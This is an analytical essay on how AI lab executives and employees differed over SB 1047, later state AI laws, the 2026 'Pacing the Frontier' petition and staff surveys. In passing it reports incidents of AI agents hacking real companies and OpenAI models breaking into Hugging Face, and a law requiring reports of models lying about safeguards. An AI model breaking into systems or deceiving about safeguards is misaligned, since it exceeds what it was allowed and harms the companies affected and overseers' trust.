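Google told lawmakers that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup. A news agency story carried by ThePrint attributes a similar warning to Meta, so both companies may have made the point, or one of the reports may have confused them. The Markup also reported that Google, Meta and Microsoft wrote at length about the bill but said little about its whistleblower protections.

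Anthropic first offered to support SB 1047 if lawmakers amended it. The company asked them to remove a proposed state agency called the Frontier Model Division, identity checks on large cloud customers, and penalties for violations that had caused no harm and posed no imminent danger, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California AI Legislation*. Lawmakers then dropped the agency, kept the identity checks, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. The think tank Brookings considered that limit the most significant amendment.

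Anthropic was the big lab friendliest to the bill. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, the same day as Kwon's, it judged that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). Amodei, who signed the letter, liked the requirement that labs write safety protocols and tell the truth about them, because nothing then stopped a lab from making misleading claims about its own tests. He also expected the threat of liability to encourage more research into preventing disasters. But he still worried that the state might use court orders to interfere too early, and he disagreed with what many employees wanted on whistleblower protections, which he thought were too broad and open to abuse.

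Musk was blunter, posting on 26 August that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill (Fortune, 2024). His company xAI planned to train models large enough for the bill to cover, so he was supporting a law that would burden his own business. But it would also have burdened OpenAI, which he was suing at the time. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the bill.

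Lab leaders were therefore divided over the bill. Of the five main labs, three opposed it, the chief executive of a fourth supported it with reservations, and the owner of the fifth supported it. A split between leaders and staff can be found only inside the three labs that opposed it.

### Who signed the employees' letter

On 9 September, with the bill on Newsom's desk, current and former lab employees published a statement asking him to sign it. They believed that "the most powerful AI models may soon pose severe risks", such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards.

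Axios counted about 120 signers, while another report gave 113. Of the 113, only 37 were working at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. The other 76, about two-thirds, had left a lab or worked somewhere that did not oppose the bill.

Some of them were senior. Chris Olah had co-founded Anthropic, and Rob Keele was head of legal at xAI. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, had moved to Anthropic that May, and Geoffrey Hinton had left Google the year before. None of the four contradicted a current employer. Leike and Hinton were free to criticise former employers, and Olah and Keele went only a little further than Amodei and Musk had.

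The best evidence of a split is that 37 current employees at the three opposing labs asked Newsom to sign a bill their companies wanted him to veto.

### What share of staff signed

The *New York Times* reported in September 2024 that OpenAI had more than 1,700 employees. Google DeepMind had roughly 4,000, an estimate based on TIME's report in August 2024 that nearly 200 of its workers, about 5% of the division, had signed an internal letter against military contracts. Meta had about 72,000 employees, most of whom did not work on AI.

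| Company | Current staff who signed | Approximate headcount | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 1,700 | 0.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 19 | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| Meta | 3 | 72,000 | 0.004% |

Meta's share means very little because its headcount includes many people who sell advertisements or run data centres. OpenAI's headcount also includes lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, so the share among its researchers may have been higher.

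These shares are lower bounds on support for the bill. If all 15 signers at OpenAI meant what they signed, at least 0.9% of its staff supported SB 1047, but the true level could have been nearly 100%. The other 1,685 people might have opposed the bill, agreed with it but disliked open letters, or never heard about the letter. Some may have been afraid to sign, especially because OpenAI had until that spring made departing staff sign contracts that restricted criticism.

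Signing rates also depend heavily on the letter. About ten times as many people at Google DeepMind signed the internal protest about military contracts as signed the public statement on SB 1047, perhaps because they cared more about weapons or preferred to complain where only colleagues could see. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter within days, threatening to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, whom it had just fired. Their colleagues were signing, doing so was likely to please Altman if he returned, and a mass walkout would have threatened the value of everybody's shares.

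Suppose employees who are very worried about catastrophe are ten times as likely to sign as everyone else. If they made up 10% of OpenAI's staff, or 170 people, then 15 signatures from the company would mean that about 4.6% of the very worried employees signed, compared with 0.46% of the other 1,530. About eight of the signers would be very worried and seven would not.

But one would also expect 15 signatures if half the company, rather than a tenth, were very worried. In that case, about 1.6% of the worried half and 0.16% of the other half would sign, giving about 14 worried signers and one other.

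Interviewing the signers would help, but only if the interviewer corrected for who tends to sign. If w is the share of all staff who are very worried, and they are ten times as likely to sign, their share of the signers is

10w / (1 + 9w).

Suppose a lab's very worried employees are ten times as likely as their colleagues to sign a letter. If 10% of the staff are very worried, they make up 53% of the signers. If 50% are, they make up 91%. A journalist who found that nine in ten signers were very worried might conclude that nearly the whole lab was, when the true figure would be about 47%. The real ratio could be higher or lower than ten. It could even be below one if the most worried researchers didn't sign because they wanted to keep a say in safety decisions, and the letter would then understate how worried the staff were.

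### Did they disagree about risk or about the bill?

The dangers that the employees named in the letter, biological weapons and cyberattacks, were no worse than those their bosses had already warned about, so the letter does not prove that staff feared AI more than their bosses did. Altman and Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. OpenAI and Meta both endorsed the bill's safety goals while opposing the bill. Kwon did not argue that catastrophe was unlikely.

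Meta is the most likely exception. LeCun, its chief AI scientist, had long dismissed talk of AI doom, so a Meta engineer who signed probably did disagree with him about risk. But only three people at Meta signed, and the other 34 worked for Altman or Hassabis.

Meta and the employees disagreed about testing. Meta's Sherman wrote that no standards existed for the tests, while the signers, some of whom built these systems, thought testing was feasible. Both could be right, because labs were already testing whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but nobody had agreed on what counted as passing.

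The disagreement with OpenAI was mostly about whether to wait for Congress. Amodei accepted that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks, but he supported the state bill because he feared Congress would not act in time. Someone who feared AI as much as he did but expected more from Congress could oppose SB 1047.

Suppose the California bill would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and a federal law would cut it by two. Suppose also that passing the state bill would prevent a federal law, which is the assumption most favorable to OpenAI. Waiting for a federal law would then be better only if Congress had more than a 50% chance of passing one in time. If the chance were 20%, waiting would cut the risk by only 0.4 points on average.

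That assumption is also doubtful, because SB 1047 had a clause yielding to any federal law that overrode it. California could have acted first and Congress could have replaced its rules later. OpenAI's case therefore depended on the bill doing a lot of damage in the meantime, for example by driving engineers away, but Kwon did not estimate how many would leave. Congress passed no comparable law that year or the next, so Amodei's doubts were justified.

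The day after Kwon wrote, two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, replied in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). Saunders had worked on the technical staff and Kokotajlo had researched AI governance, and both had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. They wrote that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "don't seem in good faith". They argued that OpenAI had already promised the White House and an international summit that it would do most of what SB 1047 required, and that the bill differed mainly in letting the state check. They pointed out that OpenAI had also warned it might leave Europe over the EU's AI Act, but had not left.

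Their best evidence was Altman's own record. They wrote that he had told Congress that government should step in, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They also quoted him saying that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us", to show that leaders in the field shared their concern. So even two of OpenAI's angriest critics accepted that Altman acknowledged the risk, and accused him of failing to act on it.

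Their argument about voluntary promises is weaker. A company can intend to keep a promise and still not want prosecutors and juries to decide whether it has done so, particularly when the tests are new and the damages could be enormous. Kokotajlo would probably reply that this is when a promise needs enforcing. He told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that OpenAI's procedures required. He believed SB 1047 would either have prevented this or led an employee to report it quickly.

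### Could money explain the argument about Congress?

A company can sincerely object to a state AI law on jurisdictional grounds and still benefit from the objection. A lab that asks for federal rules instead of state ones looks responsible, and if Congress does nothing, the lab ends up with no rules. Its leaders might not notice that this is convenient, because motivated reasoning works best when the argument is respectable, as the case for one national standard is.

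Kwon did not say whether OpenAI would have supported the same bill in Congress, which would be one test of its sincerity. In March 2025, however, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield AI companies from state laws in return for working with the federal government voluntarily. That would have displaced state rules without putting a federal SB 1047, or much else that was binding, in their place. The request fits the commercial explanation better than the one in Kwon's letter, though OpenAI would say that by 2025 competition from China had made strict rules more harmful.

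In the same month as Kwon's letter, OpenAI backed AB 3211, a California bill that would have required labels on AI-generated content. This was consistent with the letter, which had named deepfakes as a suitable subject for states. But AI-generated images cross state lines as easily as dangerous models do, so concern about a patchwork of state laws can't have been OpenAI's only reason for opposing SB 1047. Kwon could still argue that, unlike labeling, weapons of mass destruction require federal expertise.

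People who weren't selling AI made some of the same objections. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, raised concerns about SB 1047 in a letter that the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published on 7 August. She had some interest in the outcome because she represented part of Silicon Valley, but she had no shares that could lose value if a lab had to delay a product. Newsom rejected the jurisdictional argument, writing in his veto message that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act.

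Anthropic also had something to gain from supporting the bill. It already had a safety policy of the kind SB 1047 required, so the law would have burdened it less than rivals without one. The employees stood to gain too, because the bill would have made it harder for their companies to punish them. Every party had a stake in the outcome, so suspicion about motives is a poor way to decide who was right about the bill.

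### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a new approach, and Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, on their advice. According to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from the senator's office, the bill would require large labs to publish their safety protocols, report serious incidents within 15 days, and tell the state if they caught a model lying about its safeguards in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

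SB 53 was much easier for labs to accept. It created no new liability for harm caused by AI and did not require labs to be able to shut models down. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to reduce opposition, according to the California State Assembly. The state could also defer to equivalent federal rules for reporting incidents if they were introduced, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. SB 53's whistleblower protections were narrower too, covering employees whose job was to assess or manage the risks, while SB 1047 had covered nearly everyone.

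Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to let companies meet state requirements by following federal or European arrangements. The bill had dropped most of what companies had called unworkable but was still a state law, so OpenAI's reluctance is some evidence that it sincerely objected to state regulation. Its reluctance could equally mean that it disliked even light rules.

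New York passed the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating a version closer to SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it but still wanted a national standard.

While OpenAI praised the RAISE Act, its president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes candidates who favour strict AI laws. One of the group's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the act and was running for Congress. Brockman was spending his own money, but outsiders and some OpenAI researchers could reasonably wonder whether the company's praise or his spending showed what the leadership wanted.

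### OpenAI changes its position

By September 2026 the political mood had changed. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws called recent incidents, including AI agents hacking real companies, "a warning shot to us all".

OpenAI had also shifted its position, backing a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent auditing, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). SB 1047 had included annual independent audits, so on this point OpenAI had come to agree with what some of its employees wanted two years earlier. An auditing bill is still narrower than SB 1047, which would also have let the attorney general seek tens of millions of dollars after an accident.

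Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to Leading the Future, which some researchers had openly criticised. He may have changed his mind about the group, or decided the donation wasn't worth a fight with people OpenAI needed to keep.

Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson agreed that there was a lot of debate inside the company but said its positions ultimately depended on what it was seeing in its own technology. Sources close to the companies instead said that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to shape it in their favour.

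All three explanations could be partly true, and they are hard to separate because everything happened within a few months. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, which gave leaders a new reason to worry and made a public defence of light regulation more awkward. One point in favour of the researchers' account is that people outside the company were complaining about their influence. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. That source had no obvious reason to flatter the researchers, though blaming them could have been a way to put pressure on Altman.

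The best researchers could put pressure on their employers because they were hard to replace. Some had pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers. Opposing SB 1047 had looked profitable in 2024, but if the investor was right, by 2026 a lab could lose more by fighting regulation than by accepting it, because its researchers might leave.

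## Petitions by lab staff in 2026, and the executives who signed

In the letter about SB 1047, 37 employees disagreed with their own companies. Less than two years later, on 28 July 2026, lab staff published Pacing the Frontier, another statement about severe risks from AI, and this time several of their executives signed too. It came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

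### What the signers asked for

Pacing the Frontier asked only that the US government support international work on "technical and governance tools" that could control how fast automated AI development advances. It said the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until nobody can understand or control the results. Society might then need to buy time, it argued, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

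They did not ask any lab to slow down now. They also did not say how dangerous AI would have to become before a slowdown began, who would decide, or what would happen to a lab that refused. "Tools" could mean anything from a full treaty to a method of checking how much computing power a rival is using.

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". That is a fair reading of the petition's text, though some signers wanted more than it asked for. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, could easily have led readers to think that the signers wanted a slowdown immediately.

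Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the petition, according to The Decoder. Its wording was probably vague on purpose. thezvi, who supported the petition, praised the drafters for separating preparation from action, choosing the word "pacing" over "pause", and not spelling out the threat of extinction. This wording let an engineer sign without deciding whether it was time to slow down.

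Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the drafters had conceded too much. In comments that thezvi reproduced, he wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it like that. He also noted that a reader might take "emerging risks" to mean models escaping from tests, while a signer privately meant machines replacing humanity. Thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought it should stay that way.

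### Who signed

By the evening of 28 July, 1,134 people had signed. Nolan reported more than 1,200 the next day, and Simon Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 on 2 August, by which time Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had joined. The petition gained only 190 names in the five days after its launch. The organisers had probably collected most of the signatures while the text was still circulating privately, so the first-day total is a poor measure of how staff reacted to the publicity.

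Everyone on the list appears with an employer, including the 267 people who withheld their names. The signers had all passed an identity check, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026). Outsiders can look up the 867 named signers but have to take the organisers' word for the rest. The first-day list that akrolsmir copied gives these shares:

| Employer | Signers | Anonymous | Share anonymous | Company's response that week |
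|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% | Endorsed the petition |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% | Endorsed the petition |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% | No official comment at first |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% | Chief executive criticised talk of "doom" |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% | – |

Almost a quarter of Anthropic's signers were anonymous, even though its chief executive signed and the company endorsed the petition. This suggests that people didn't withhold their names mainly to hide from their employers. They may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers on the internet, or worried about how signing would affect their next job.

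Fear of the employer is a more plausible reason for anonymity at Google, where staff could not yet tell how the company would react. There, 67 signers withheld their names. About 41 would have done so at the rate of the other three labs, and the difference is too large to put down to chance. Meta's low share of anonymous signers is harder to interpret. The most nervous people there may not have signed at all, and if four more of its 62 signers had withheld their names, its share would have matched Anthropic's.

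Signing rates also differed between labs. In Andrew Trask's count, which thezvi reproduced, 9.8% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The DeepMind figure is too high, because Trask divided 199 signers from all of Google, including its cloud business, by DeepMind's headcount of 10,219 alone.

About 0.9% of OpenAI's staff and 0.5% of DeepMind's signed the SB 1047 letter in 2024, so both rates had risen roughly fourfold. The number of signers at Meta rose from three to 62. Like the earlier figures, these are lower bounds on support. The increases could have come from staff becoming more worried, as the Hugging Face break-in gave them reason to be. But this petition also asked for much less than SB 1047 would have required, and OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported the petition.

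Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, had the highest signing rate of the three companies. OpenAI, which gave an official endorsement and whose chief scientist signed, came second. Google, which was silent at first, came last. An engineer at Anthropic risked little by signing something Amodei had signed. But Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI, so it might have come first even if Amodei hadn't signed.

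### Which executives signed

Dario Amodei signed, as did Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. The signers from OpenAI included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, also signed. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk were not on the first-day list.

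Of the five main labs' chief executives, only Amodei signed, while the top scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all did. Among these few people, signing was related more to the kind of work they do than to their rank. Pachocki and Zhao are as much a part of their companies' leadership as Altman and Zuckerberg, but they spend more of their time on research.

Altman's absence from the signatories is weak evidence that he disagreed. The day after the launch, he told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios. He said slowing down as models became more capable was "in everyone's interest". Two weeks earlier, Hassabis had publicly proposed a US-led international body that could slow the whole industry if necessary, Huxiu reported.

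Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the petition. Anthropic linked the petition to its own research on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI was vaguer about timing, writing that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". It also said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

When staff and executives at Anthropic and OpenAI signed the petition, its position was already close to company policy. In early June, Anthropic had become the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The following week, Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Staff may have influenced these policies earlier in the year, but the petition itself cannot have won their executives over.

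OpenAI helped draft the petition, which also makes it less independent than it looked. A company that helps write its employees' petition can keep out anything awkward, such as a request that the company itself slow down. Still, managers probably did not put much pressure on people to sign. About 3% of OpenAI's staff had signed on the first day, whereas more than 90% signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return.

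Meta's leaders disagreed in public. On the day Zhao, the chief scientist, signed, chief executive Zuckerberg complained that the rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. He also told the *New York Times* that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values". Zhao wrote in a comment on the petition that frontier labs were "very close" to AI that could beat the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, and that this would bring unprecedented risks. The 61 other Meta employees who signed were closer to Zhao's position than to Zuckerberg's.

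### What the signers wrote

Seventy people left public comments on the first day, all in a personal capacity. About 7.5% of the named signers commented, compared with 1.9% of the anonymous ones, so the comments over-represent people who were willing to be quoted. Zhao was the only one of the five research chiefs and chief executives named above to comment, so the comments are much better evidence of what staff think than of what leaders think.

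Roughly a quarter of the commenters were frightened by the way AI development was already going. David Clyde, who works at OpenAI on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model), was "quite afraid of all paths I see" that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, wrote that the industry was trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them, and called this "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Michael Tontchev, who leads work on safety tests at Meta, compared trying to control superhuman AI to playing chess against a superintelligence, where "you will just lose". He expected superhuman AI within three to ten years.

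An anonymous Anthropic employee said people inside the companies were debating whether AI would be advancing itself beyond human control "in two years or four". The employee was terrified that politicians still suspected the labs of exaggerating for marketing.

Others wanted only the option to slow down. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world might never need, but she thought nobody could safely invent it in the middle of a crisis. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that Claude was doing more of his team's work every month. He did not know whether or where the acceleration would stop, and thought it prudent to be able to slow down. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, wanted "much more clarity" about what pacing meant and supported international cooperation to define it.

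Four commenters worried about how governments or a few powerful organisations might use the new tools. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped they would not be "expansive or excessive". His colleague Joseph Krisciunas called his endorsement conflicted, because he opposed regulatory capture and was "deeply wary" of how any government might use such powerful technology. Brandon Houghton, also at OpenAI, feared that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced systems into private hands. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller lab, wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate power, but he signed because he thought a mechanism invented in a hurry would be worse.

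Francesca Surraco of Anthropic, by contrast, thought AI was too consequential to leave to voluntary commitments and called for "binding regulatory oversight" now. She and Krisciunas signed the same sentence, but they might well have disagreed about SB 1047.

Nearly twenty commenters complained about competition or a race, and some blamed commercial pressure. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that safety got brief, well-intentioned attention "before it's right back to the race again". Toby Scales, a security chief in Google's cloud business, did not want the transformation "shaped solely by the demands of capital markets". Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed in October in a separate dispute, thought companies' default incentives would make the race to automate research too fast for safety. Swante Scholz worried that Google was "contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely.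 All four used their own names, so at least some staff felt able to criticise their industry, and even their employer, in public.

### How one signature can cover very different estimates

None of the 70 commenters gave a probability of catastrophe, but they clearly differed widely on how likely it was. Tontchev expected humans to lose if a rogue superintelligence emerged. An anonymous Google employee wanted to spend time understanding AI "even if the risk is very low". An anonymous commenter at Meta thought people had exaggerated the security capabilities of frontier models, but feared that even moderately good ones could attack hospitals.

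Because the petition was about creating an option, people with very different fears could all have good reason to sign it. Suppose there is a probability q that the world will one day need to slow AI down, and that having the tools ready would then cut the risk of catastrophe by d. If L is the loss from a catastrophe and C is the cost of developing the tools, the effort is worthwhile when

q × d × L > C.

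A very worried engineer might put q at 80% and d at 10 percentage points, so the tools would cut the risk by 8 points on average. A colleague who puts q at 5% and d at 1 point would expect a cut of 0.05 points. The first engineer expects 160 times as much benefit, but both should sign if the tools are cheap to develop, because even a 0.05-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe is worth a lot.

Jacob Coxon and Amodei both signed. Within seven weeks, Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, which Amodei still ran, in protest at what the company was doing.

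### Did leaders and staff now agree?

The petition can be read as a sign that much of the split seen in 2024 had closed. Executives and engineers both signed its claim that AI might soon advance beyond human control. Jon Wolverton, a senior software engineer at Google, wrote that competition was holding back labs' work on catastrophic risks "even though most industry leaders have an uncomfortably high probability" of things going terribly wrong. If he is right, leaders and staff had similar fears, and the leaders kept building because their rivals did.

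The opposing view is that the executives gave up almost nothing by signing. The Next Web quoted Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, as writing, "It is their company. They could just stop." The petition did not bind any lab. The Trump administration had also argued that international AI governance would put the United States at a disadvantage against China, so the signers could not have expected a quick agreement that would delay their next model.

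A signature that requires little sacrifice is weak evidence of commitment, because people who are not committed will sign too. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain executive would accept a binding limit on his own lab. If 90% of willing executives and 60% of unwilling ones would sign a petition like this, his signature raises the chance only to 60%. If he instead takes a step that requires more sacrifice, one that half of willing executives but only 5% of unwilling ones would take, the chance rises to 91%.

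On the same made-up numbers, an executive who refuses even the easy step of signing is only 20% likely to accept a binding limit. Zuckerberg's public scorn may therefore be better evidence of his position than Amodei's signature is of Amodei's. This inference doesn't apply to Altman or Hassabis, because both had supported the idea in other ways.

Sinofsky's objection applies much better to Amodei than to a typical signer, because a chief executive can order a slowdown, subject to his board and investors. An engineer at the same company doesn't have that power, and asking the government to help is one of the few ways she can change what the whole industry does.

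Even a chief executive has reasons to go to the government, because a lab that slows down alone may fall behind, and rivals that agree to slow down together could break antitrust law. Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI both mentioned antitrust when explaining why they had signed. Penington added that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

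But the labs could have done more without waiting for Washington. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed the petition and wanted labs to start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. A pause of a few weeks sets a lab back much less than falling a year behind, but it shows that competition left the labs some room to stop.

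The economist Christian Catalini, a critic of the petition, asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. The signers had asked for an international effort because of this concern, though they disagreed about how it should work. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start. His colleague Dylan Moore supported tools for pacing but wanted the United States to keep its lead.

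Other critics repeated the accusation that big labs use safety rules to hold back smaller competitors. The Next Web called it "a charge, not a proven motive", and the petition was too vague about the rules to show whether the accusation was true.

Even if the executives sacrificed nothing by signing, their signatures can be useful when people are wrong about what their rivals think. Suppose researchers at every lab would support a coordinated slowdown but believe that everyone else wants to race. Then none of them has much reason to speak up. A public list of names can correct that mistake. Schulman and Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, gave similar reasons for signing. Klingner wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in the US and China, and at the various labs, can see that the others want to slow down.

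### Costlier requests and promises

In February 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

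An executive at either company who agreed to that request might have had to give up a contract and anger the government, whereas the executives who signed in July were asking the government to act. Yet almost twice as many people at Google and OpenAI signed the February letter as signed Pacing the Frontier on its first day, when 521 did. Weapons and surveillance may have troubled more people than automated AI research did, but staff were evidently willing to sign in large numbers even when granting the request could hurt their employers.

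Some executives did make more demanding promises after the petition. In September, Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress, and he asked for an antitrust waiver so that labs could coordinate. Constantin (2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*) reported that Altman would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Altman also told Oreskovic (2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*) that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon.

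Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would require some sacrifice but thought it was worthwhile to maintain confidence in American companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). The next day, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that Altman would slow AI down without waiting for Congress.

Altman's statements are better evidence than the July petition, because they were about what OpenAI itself would do, and outsiders could later check whether it had done so. But they were still promises, and they came after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, when staying silent would have made OpenAI look like the less careful company. They are therefore a poor guide to what Altman would have agreed to in July.

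## What surveys of AI researchers and lab staff measured

Unlike a petition, which counts only the people who agree to sign, a survey can put the same question to everyone at a company and keep their answers private. To find out whether leaders worry less than staff, a pollster could ask both groups for a risk estimate and publish the answers by rank. Neither the best-known surveys of AI researchers nor the poll that Anthropic ran among its own employees in August 2026 did this.

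### Anthropic's poll of its staff

Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all departments between 9 and 12 August. Over the following two weeks, the polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

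The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study. They differed mainly about the future, including the future of their own jobs. On average, staff thought AI could handle 75% of their working time by 2030, compared with 28% for employed adults. Some of this gap may come from experience. Among Anthropic's staff, 59% said AI cut the time a task took to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who used AI at work.

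Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues took this to mean that the groups have much the same theory of how automation affects jobs, but different experience of what AI can do. They also fed each person's answers into an economic model, which implied US economic growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the median adult and 17.1% for the median employee.

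The questions covered what AI will be able to do, how widely people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and whether displaced workers will find new jobs. They did not ask about catastrophic risk. The main results pool all employees' answers, so they don't show whether executives answered differently from engineers.

A forecast of capabilities doesn't show how much risk the forecaster expects. Two employees might both expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, even if one looks forward to a cure for Alzheimer's and the other fears losing control of the system that makes the discovery.

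Even the comparison with the public is a little uneven. Between 12% and 21% of adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Counting them would have lowered the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip questions. Public opinion was also changing quickly. The 39% had risen to 44% when Morning Consult repeated the survey in late September.

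### Why a poll by an employer can mislead

Anthropic had roughly 5,400 employees that summer, judging by Andrew Trask's count of petition signers, so about a quarter of them answered the poll. Those who didn't answer could matter as much as those who don't sign a petition, because very worried employees might be more eager than their colleagues to answer a question about catastrophe, or more afraid to.

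Employees may doubt that a poll run by their employer is anonymous, even if the employer promises it is. Reporting the answers by rank would give them more reason for doubt. For example, if six of a company's eight top executives answer and their average is 30%, colleagues could make a fair guess at who said what.

Anthropic tracks seniority. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring. Anthropic could probably split a staff poll by seniority too, but its most senior people would lose some privacy. An outside pollster could reduce that problem by pooling answers from executives at all five main labs, although this would hide any differences between the companies.

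The employer also chooses what to ask and what to publish. Anthropic released its survey on 16 October, ten days before its prospectus. Investors were likely to welcome the finding that nine in ten employees expected Nobel-level AI within about four years. They might have been less pleased if the survey had found, for example, that a third of employees expected a disaster. A lab could withhold a result like that. There is no evidence that Anthropic did so, and it acknowledged in its prospectus that people inside the company were worried about existential risk.

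Staff may not form their views independently of their leaders. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* article about how Dario Amodei leads the company through essays, long Slack memos and twice-monthly talks. The *Post* wrote that his output had established "a constellation of beliefs". If a survey found that Anthropic's engineers and Amodei gave similar risk estimates, the agreement could reflect either independent judgment or his influence on them.

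### AI researchers in 2023

Academic surveys avoid some of these problems because no employer runs them. Grace, Stewart and colleagues carried out what was then the largest survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2023 they emailed people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. They offered respondents $50 and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting mainly people with strong feelings about AI risk. They got 2,778 responses, or 15% of the people they reached.

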